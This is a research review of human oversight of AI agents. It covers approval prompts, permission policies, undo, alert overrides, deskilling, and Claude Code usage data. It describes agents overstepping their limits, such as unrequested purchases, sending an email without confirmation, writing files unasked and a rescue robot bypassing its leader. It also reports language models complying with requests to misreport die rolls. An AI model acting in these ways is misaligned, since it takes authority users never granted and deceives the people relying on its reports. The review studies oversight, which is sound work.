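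Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested for synergy in a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI pairs did significantly worse than the better partner alone. Martech Zone gives the effect as Hedges' *g* of −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The pairs usually did better than people working by themselves, so Martech Zone's article misreads the result when it claims that pairs did worse than either partner alone.

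The average combines tasks with different results. MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the work was done, announced that human-AI pairs often fell short on decision-making tasks but showed promise on creative ones. In a fuller account, the school added that pairs were more likely to succeed on tasks where people working alone outperformed the AI system.

An example shows why synergy is difficult in decisions. Suppose an agent correctly decides whether to pay or hold an invoice 90% of the time, a clerk does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

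| Who is right | Share of invoices |
|---|---|
| Both | 72% |
| Only the agent | 18% |
| Only the clerk | 8% |
| Neither | 2% |

The clerk can change the result only when they disagree. If she always follows the agent, the pair is right 90% of the time. Now suppose that, among these disagreements, she overrules a share *r* of the agent's wrong answers and a share *s* of its right ones. The pair's accuracy becomes

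90% + 8%·r − 18%·s

The pair is more accurate than the agent alone only if *r*, the share of the agent's wrong answers that the clerk overrules, is more than 2.25 times *s*, the share of its right answers that she overrules. A clerk who overrules half of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones has some ability to tell them apart, but the pair is still less accurate than the agent alone, at 89.5%. If the agent's accuracy rises to 98%, *r* has to be more than 12 times *s*.

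People who are better than the AI system at a task are probably also better at judging which of its answers to accept. That would explain why human-AI pairs did well in those cases. In creative work, a person can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest instead of choosing between two complete answers.

The meta-analysis covers studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, according to The Living Library, so its average is a poor guide to work with today's agents. Judging a team against the better partner alone is also a demanding standard, because a department may not know in advance which partner is better at a particular job. Newer results do not necessarily address synergy. For example, clinicians with an AI system outperformed clinicians with conventional resources in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, but that comparison is evidence only of augmentation.

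### Dividing the work by risk

The clerk in the example above sees the agent's answer to every invoice and has to decide when to overrule it. A department could instead use the agent's estimates to decide which invoices need the most human attention.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a version of this in breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

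*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) cites earlier reports on the trial that found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. If repeat readings and discussions are ignored, cutting 44% from two readings per woman leaves 1.12, so about 88% of the mammograms must have had a single reader. epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with a higher rate of false positives. In each group, screening wrongly raised suspicion in about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer.

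The researchers measured interval cancers because higher detection alone does not show how many dangerous cancers the readers still missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 randomly assigned women, HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without.

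Those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than a set margin, and found that it was not. ecancer's claim that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12% is stronger than this difference can support.

Radiologists who receive AI advice on every case weigh it in every judgement, so a wrong suggestion can lead them to abandon a correct reading. If the system's risk score is used for routing instead, an error changes how many people look at a mammogram, but at least one radiologist still reads it and can find a cancer that the system rated unlikely. The work can also go ahead without anyone first deciding whether to overrule the system.

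In the earlier payments example, most of the savings from a second review come from the riskiest payments. Suppose 20 payments in 1,000 are wrong, and a risk score places 16 of them in the riskiest tenth. A manager reviews every payment and catches 60% of errors, and a second reviewer would catch 60% of what remains. If an error costs $2,900 on average, the second review saves about $111 per payment in the riskiest tenth but only $3.09 per payment in the rest, where each review costs $3. If the same convincing fakes deceive both reviewers, the second review of a low-risk payment loses money.

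MASAI does not show how much routing alone contributed, because the radiologists also saw the system's marks, which are a form of advice. A score can also become advice if reviewers look less carefully at a payment because they know it scored low. A department can reduce this risk by hiding the score from reviewers. It can also send a random sample of low-scoring payments to a second reviewer to learn how many errors a single reviewer misses.

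## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can look at the mammogram again. Someone approving an agent's action has less evidence, because they have to predict the action's effects, often from only a technical description. They may have to do this many times a day.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how poor the descriptions in approval prompts can be. In one example, a user asks the coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file, and Codex asks permission to run a shell script. Checking the script takes more skill than making the edit. A short command can be worse, because it looks harmless. If a program includes a malicious component, the ordinary command to build it can also copy the user's login keys, but the approval prompt shows only the build command.

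In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control. Users could also decide once about a whole kind of action by setting rules in advance.

### Three ways to give permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these three approaches. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody requested. Yan described every action in plain language, so participants did not have to interpret code.

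- Under *per-action approval*, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- Under *automated review*, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand. Eight ran without a prompt, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- Under *advance rules*, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

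| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group.

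The rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably save time. The adjusted estimate was 13 seconds saved compared with per-action approval, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the savings to grow over more days, since people set the rules only once.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, a person approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

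The 66.8% approval rate is hard to compare with the other two, because people who objected to a whole category could choose "never" and avoid its prompts. But this cannot explain why more overreach went ahead in this group, since the figure was 60.4% of all overreach, including the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already done some of the checking, but the experiment did not test that.

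Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in that group, the difference from per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

The automated reviewer flagged all seven cases of overreach and only three necessary actions, but people then approved nearly half of the overreach. Its prompts did not indicate that an action went beyond the task, which may matter because people answered differently when a question included this information. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about similar actions and stated when the user had not requested them. In the rules group, people later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind for which they had answered "never". A simple remedy to test would be to include in each prompt the request that the action serves, or a note that there is none.

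Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. At least 84% of people in each group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many users would welcome such a call. Approving an action also authorises it, so the share of overreach that people blocked is only loosely comparable to the 60% of errors the reviewer catches in the earlier payment example.

### Whether people guard irreversible actions better

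If people took reversibility into account, they should have refused a permanent deletion more often than a small purchase. The approval rates show little sign of this:

| Unrequested action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Advance rules ("ask" only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spend:* add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| *Spend:* buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
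| *Send:* call the airport | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| *Send:* post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| *Delete:* permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| *Read:* recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| *Read:* private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Under per-action approval, 12 of 34 people allowed the deletion, the same number as allowed the insurance. With so few people, the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 22% to 52%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The deletion was also a weak test because, although it was irreversible, few people would miss an old timesheet.

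People in all three groups were most wary of the public post. A user can delete a post, but other people may already have read it, and this one would have told strangers that the user was away. The two actions in the "send" category had the highest and lowest approval rates, which suggests that a single rule for everything an agent sends is too coarse.

People were most likely to rule out access to private data in advance. Ten of the 35 chose "never" for it, while the other three categories received six "never" rules combined. People may have felt that a disclosure is irreversible, but Yan's preliminary questions may also have encouraged this choice, because both private-data examples described access the user had not requested. Every other category had one requested example and one unrequested.

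As in the simulator experiments, participants had nothing real to lose, so the approval rates are a poor guide to what people would allow at work. The comparison between the three designs is more informative, because all three lacked real stakes.

The session also took only about 11 minutes. The people who answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach, so there was no sign of approval fatigue. But 18 decisions at about eight seconds each are a light workload, and records from real products are better evidence on fatigue. Bad approvals had no consequences, so participants could not learn from them.

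### When the agent does not ask

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people react to an agent that acts without a final check. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task they rated the agent on five-point scales.

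| Average rating | Email | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.70 | 4.30 to 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.10 | 3.80 to 3.95 |
| Wish for the agent to ask first | 4.65 | 2.40 to 2.85 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview or confirmation, although most thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases where the task succeeds but the user regrets that the agent acted without authorisation.

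The schedule is a clearer example of overreach than the email. Eight students were surprised to find that the agent had also written a file to their folder without telling them. The email task was to draft and send the message, but one student who acknowledged telling the agent to send it still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from the quality of the result.

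The students had the least desire to approve the agent's actions when it checked the assignment, even though this had higher stakes than sending the email. Reversibility may explain the difference, because the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, whereas a sent email could not be undone. But the email was also visible to someone else and would be socially awkward if it went wrong. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes, and call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently while holding the stakes constant.

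People who want to be asked before an agent acts may still approve actions they should reject. Yan's participants were able to decide, and every group approved at least 40% of the overreach prompts. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) found a similar preference for keeping control when 56 people judged AI answers to questions about videos. When asked how they would handle a similar task in future, participants chose to use the AI and verify its output in 59% of trials, and to delegate fully in only 12%. Stating this preference took no effort, whereas verifying the output would have.

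An agent that has overstepped might regain trust by accepting less authority. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) tested this with 30 people, who each led two robots in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. RescueBot explored and normally asked the leader before using HelperBot, which the leader controlled. After about four minutes, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it without asking the leader first. It then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also lowered its own level of automation and offered a button that stopped it from calling on HelperBot.

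| Average trust score | Before the overstep | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and less authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust did not recover in either group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With 15 people in each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Nine of the 15 people with the button used it, and five of those nine had lifted the ban by the end, so some people apparently wanted to control the permission without withdrawing it permanently.

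Technical problems may have hidden a benefit. The simulation slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second, and some participants complained about slow or idle robots. At least one participant seems not to have noticed the overstep, having reported that the robots followed every decision. The overstep only diverted a robot to useful work for a while, so the result provides little evidence of how people would respond to an agent that has paid the wrong supplier.

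### Delegating by rules or by goals

People can also use delegation to avoid asking openly for something they know is wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls and received one cent for each point reported, so overstating the rolls earned them more. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

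| How participants made the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a first study of 597 people and a second of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think vague methods make cheating easier because people don't have to spell it out. Someone who turns the dial only expresses an interest in profit and doesn't have to state that a 2 should become a 6, as they would when writing a rule.

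The 15% figure comes from a somewhat harsh classification. The dial had seven positions, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a person who chose a middle setting out of uncertainty counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, so the classification does not account for them.

Delegating by goal creates a similar temptation in an accounts department. A manager who tells her agent to "keep as much cash as possible this month" can let it pay small suppliers late without deciding that herself. Requiring her approval for each late payment would force her to decide, but the experiments did not test whether such a requirement makes people more honest.

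Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language behaved more like those who set rules than those who used the dial. About a quarter classified their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and in the die game they did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of people. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, despite a financial incentive to comply. In contrast, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to current systems. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

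### Experiments on undo

Very few experiments directly vary whether people can undo an agent's actions. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) came closest with TaskVM, an interface that shows what an agent should change, what it must leave alone and what the applications currently display. It marks each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a further action can make up for it. Thirty-seven people used both TaskVM and a conversational interface while watching replayed executions with the same outcomes.

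People felt better able to recover from errors with TaskVM and trusted the agent more. Undo was only one of its features, so the experiment cannot show how much undo contributed. Greater trust also does not necessarily mean better decisions. The agent's results were the same with both interfaces, so the extra trust could reflect better information or a false sense of security.

Other studies test recovery after an agent has acted. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorted agents' actions by how far people can undo them and found that some restorations in the version-control system Git and in web browsers did not work as expected. Using these categories to decide when to ask for approval covered more of the risky actions but slightly increased the number of prompts for harmless ones. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) had 30 people watch pairs of videos of agents trying to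 repair harm and choose the better repair. Their choices are evidence of what people want after an error, rather than what they approve beforehand.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the system held the changes in the other three for the user to review. It also needed fewer user interactions on 112 routine tasks, with the same 99% success rate. But users still have to approve the changes at the end, in a larger batch, so the benefit partly depends on how carefully they review them.

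None of these studies randomly gave only some participants the ability to undo actions and then compared what the two groups approved. Yan suggests a short hold for reversible actions but did not test one.

Being able to undo an action could make people careless before or after it, and the earlier payment example suggests that carelessness afterwards is the greater danger. In that example, adding a hold to an approval gate saves money even if reviewers stop catching errors, as long as staff notice 95% of errors in time. But the hold costs more than it saves if reviewers keep catching 60% of errors and staff notice fewer than about 86% of the rest in time. An experiment on undo therefore has to record both what people approve and how closely they watch afterwards.

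## Records of automation and AI agents in use

Unlike these short experiments, workplace records cover months or years of ordinary work with real patients and files. Some of the longest records come from medicine, where hospitals have logged doctors' responses to computer warnings since at least 2000.

### Overridden prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them, depending on the study. In the studies where pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, they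 judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

An override rate alone can't show whether the doctors or the alerts are at fault. If an alert is useless 95% of the time, a careful doctor will override it 95% of the time, and a doctor who never reads it may override it about as often. The table illustrates this with figures from Nanji et al., one of the 23 studies. Its last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

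| Type of alert | Overridden | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, yet inappropriate overrides were about eleven times as common for the kidney alerts. (Poly and colleagues' summary gives 27% as the lowest appropriate share for kidney alerts, which overlooks the 12% in their own table.)

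The share of appropriate overrides doesn't measure attention either. A doctor who overrides every allergy alert without reading it will still be right whenever the alert is useless. To find out whether she reads them, a hospital would have to compare how often she overrides useful alerts with how often she overrides useless ones. This requires reviewing the alerts she accepted as well as the ones she overrode.

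The reviewers' choice of prescribers also matters. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices, of which prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate, though some of the rest put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which appears to be the source of the 29.4% figure, drew 200 of its 300 overrides from frequent overriders, so the figure for all prescribers there could be higher.

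One of the most common reasons doctors gave for an override was "will monitor". This amounts to a promise to notice any harm in time to reverse it, and it justifies the override only if someone keeps that promise. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

Many systems also produce more alerts than anyone could consider properly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted about 4.4 million in two Saudi hospitals. For inpatients, the software issued more than three alerts per drug ordered. Prescribers overrode 95% of all alerts, and 37.7% had no recorded reason. Allergy overrides were among those that reviewers most often judged inappropriate, the reverse of Nanji's result. A hospital therefore can't safely switch off a type of alert just because another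 hospital found it useless.

### Colonoscopies without AI

Alert records show how people respond to a running system. Bainbridge also worried about how well people work when the system is off, and a set of Polish hospital records is relevant to that concern.

During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021, and *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the doctors' unassisted work before and after. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

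The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate was 28.4% across 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and 22.4% across the 648 done with the software off in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

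Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The mix of patients may also have changed, and a statistical adjustment could only partly correct for this because the records lacked a reason for referral for 37% of patients.

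The colonoscopies done with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such software had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Perhaps the doctors' own detection had fallen so far that the software made up only part of the loss. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered detection both with and without the software.

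Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that if regular use of AI makes doctors perform worse without it, the unassisted groups in earlier trials may have done worse than ordinary doctors would, which would have made the software look better than it was.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, which would be expected if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same in both periods, though these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

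Osmani also doubts that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may have changed their habits instead, which would be easier to reverse. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. For each phase, the table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

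| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases. Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work unaided again.

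However, the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the change allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Learning could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura et al., in which unassisted detection did not decline. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study a reassuring signal.

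In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may sensibly shift their attention to other parts of the job when software takes over some of the searching, but that this becomes unsafe if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses that needs proper trials.

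An accounts department could adopt the advice without waiting for the trials. If a clerk matched twenty invoices by hand each month, some with planted errors, the department would learn whether she could still do it, and the practice might help her keep the skill.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large study of agents at work, draws on two sources. Sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, show tasks from start to finish, but nearly all concern software. Requests from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models cover more kinds of work, but Anthropic could examine those requests only one action at a time.

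Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve each action. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports, from Anthropic's data, that users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes approval fatigue to repeated prompts. This is plausible, but neither an approval rate nor an override rate can prove it, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of an agent's proposed actions if 2% were wrong.

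Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This would mean that experienced users supervise better, or at least more efficiently. They could also be supervising less and interrupting more for other reasons.

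Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it, so interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

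Turns also differ in how much work they contain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a prompt from a novice at the task set off about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but if new and experienced users differed by as much, new users would interrupt 1.0 times per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. However, much of the gap between novices and experts reflects other differences, such as the kind of work they do. After adjusting for these, an expert's prompt set off only about 40% more actions than a novice's. With that gap, experienced users would interrupt about 1.3 times per 100 actions, more than new users. The published rates therefore don't show whether experienced users interrupt more often per action.

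Combining the two trends is also a problem because the interruption rate covers all interactive sessions, including those in which people approved actions by hand. Experienced users might watch closely in some sessions and leave the agent alone in others, and the unwatched sessions are the ones that would worry an employer.

The users at the far end of the chart are also unusual. The chart covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so users who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared the following February must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad experience with it had probably stopped using it long before. Some of the increase in automatic approval may therefore come from cautious users leaving, rather than from anyone becoming more trusting. Anthropic adds that some users may simply have changed a default setting to suit their preferences.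 The company has since changed that default on several plans, so newer records will have a different starting point.

Records from customers' agents fit the more worrying interpretation somewhat better. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, which explains the difference. But people were still less involved in the tasks where a mistake is probably hardest to spot.

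The agent's questions may partly compensate, though not when it is confidently wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. In 11%, it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

Anthropic also reports that its own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is the best evidence that people can intervene less without getting worse results. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the models and the product were improving over the same months.

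The records are good evidence that people supervise differently as they gain experience, but weak evidence that they supervise better. Testing for improvement would require counting the harmful actions that new and experienced users failed to stop on comparable tasks. Anthropic, which sells the agent, nevertheless advises against requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". That warning is fair, but the usage figures don't show that watching and interrupting catches more errors than approving each action.

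Anthropic acknowledges that software is also an unusually favourable case. A programmer can run the agent's code, test it and compare it with the previous version before releasing it. A clerk can't test a payment this way, because sending it moves the money.

### How much latitude people grant

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell back somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise did not jump when new models came out, which suggests to Anthropic that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

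It supports this with a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's measures task difficulty and its own measures elapsed time. A 50% success rate is also far too low for many kinds of work, such as running a department's payments unsupervised. People who grant an agent less latitude than it could use may be allowing for the consequences of its failures.

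### Why few irreversible actions can carry most of the risk

Anthropic also had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to make up 0.8%.

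That last figure is reassuring only if errors in irreversible actions cost about as much as errors in other actions. In the earlier example, an error cost $14.75 on average in a draft and $2,900 in a payment. If an agent made errors at the same rate in both, and 0.8% of its actions were payments and the rest drafts, payments would account for about 61% of the expected cost of errors.

The percentage also depends on how many small steps come before the irreversible one. If, for each job, an agent makes 124 tool calls to read invoices, look up orders and prepare a payment, then releases the money with the 125th, 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every job ends with one. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents work that takes many calls, such as repeated edits to files. It could not link customers' calls into whole jobs, so it could not calculate the share of jobs that included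 an irreversible step.

An even more useful missing figure is how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls had a safeguard or a person involved. The percentages for safeguards, human involvement and irreversibility each cover all the calls, so they don't show this overlap. If nearly all the irreversible calls had one or the other, people would already be basing an agent's latitude on whether its actions can be reversed, but the totals are equally compatible with none of them having a safeguard.

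Using Claude to judge whether a person was involved adds uncertainty. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper limit. When Claude identified no human involvement, it was nearly always right, so at least about a quarter of the calls went ahead without anyone visibly involved. Some customers may review the results later, outside the traffic Anthropic can see.

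Reversibility is especially hard to judge from a single call, which may not show whether anyone will notice a mistake in time. Claude's risk ratings are also an uncertain guide to reversibility. On a scale of 1 to 10, it rated retrieving patients' medical records 4.4 on average and trading cryptocurrency automatically for profit 2.2, even though a bad trade can lose money permanently. Anthropic could not determine whether the trades were simulated, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests rather than real attacks.

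All of this traffic belongs to one company, and nearly half of it concerned software engineering. Finance made up no more than a few percent, so the averages are a poor guide to agents that handle payments. Anthropic also cites two studies by other researchers. Yang et al. (2025) found that productivity and learning tasks dominated the use of a product from Perplexity, an AI search company. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. This finding is as ambiguous as the rise in automatic approval, since experienced developers may accept more code because they check it faster or because they ask for better code.

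### Who makes the decisions

In its June study, Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, and about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

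This resembles Miller's description of a supervisor who sets a task and leaves the details to a subordinate. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The split between planning and execution counts every decision equally, though some execution decisions have serious consequences. If a clerk tells an agent to pay every overdue supplier by Friday, she has made the plan, but the agent chooses which bank details to use for each supplier. A wrong choice can send the money to a fraudster, even though the clerk did most of the planning.

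Knowledge of the work may help people direct an agent and recover when it goes wrong. Anthropic measured how often sessions achieved what the user wanted, with firm evidence such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate expertise in 28% to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, the share meeting this standard rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

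This pattern may come partly from the method. Claude inferred users' expertise from the same transcripts that showed how their sessions went, partly by noting whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people whose sessions went well may have looked more expert. The comparison accounted for the type and value of the task, but people who know a subject may still choose problems that an agent can solve.

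Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A programmer can discard a bad edit before anyone else sees it, but a faulty deployment may affect customers before she can roll it back. If people keep handing over more of this work, February's figure of 0.8% may soon be out of date.

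## Surveys and user reports of delegating to AI agents

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people whether they read an approval prompt and what would have made them refuse, but the answers depend on what people noticed and still remember. Most of this research concerns software developers.

### How much autonomy developers accept

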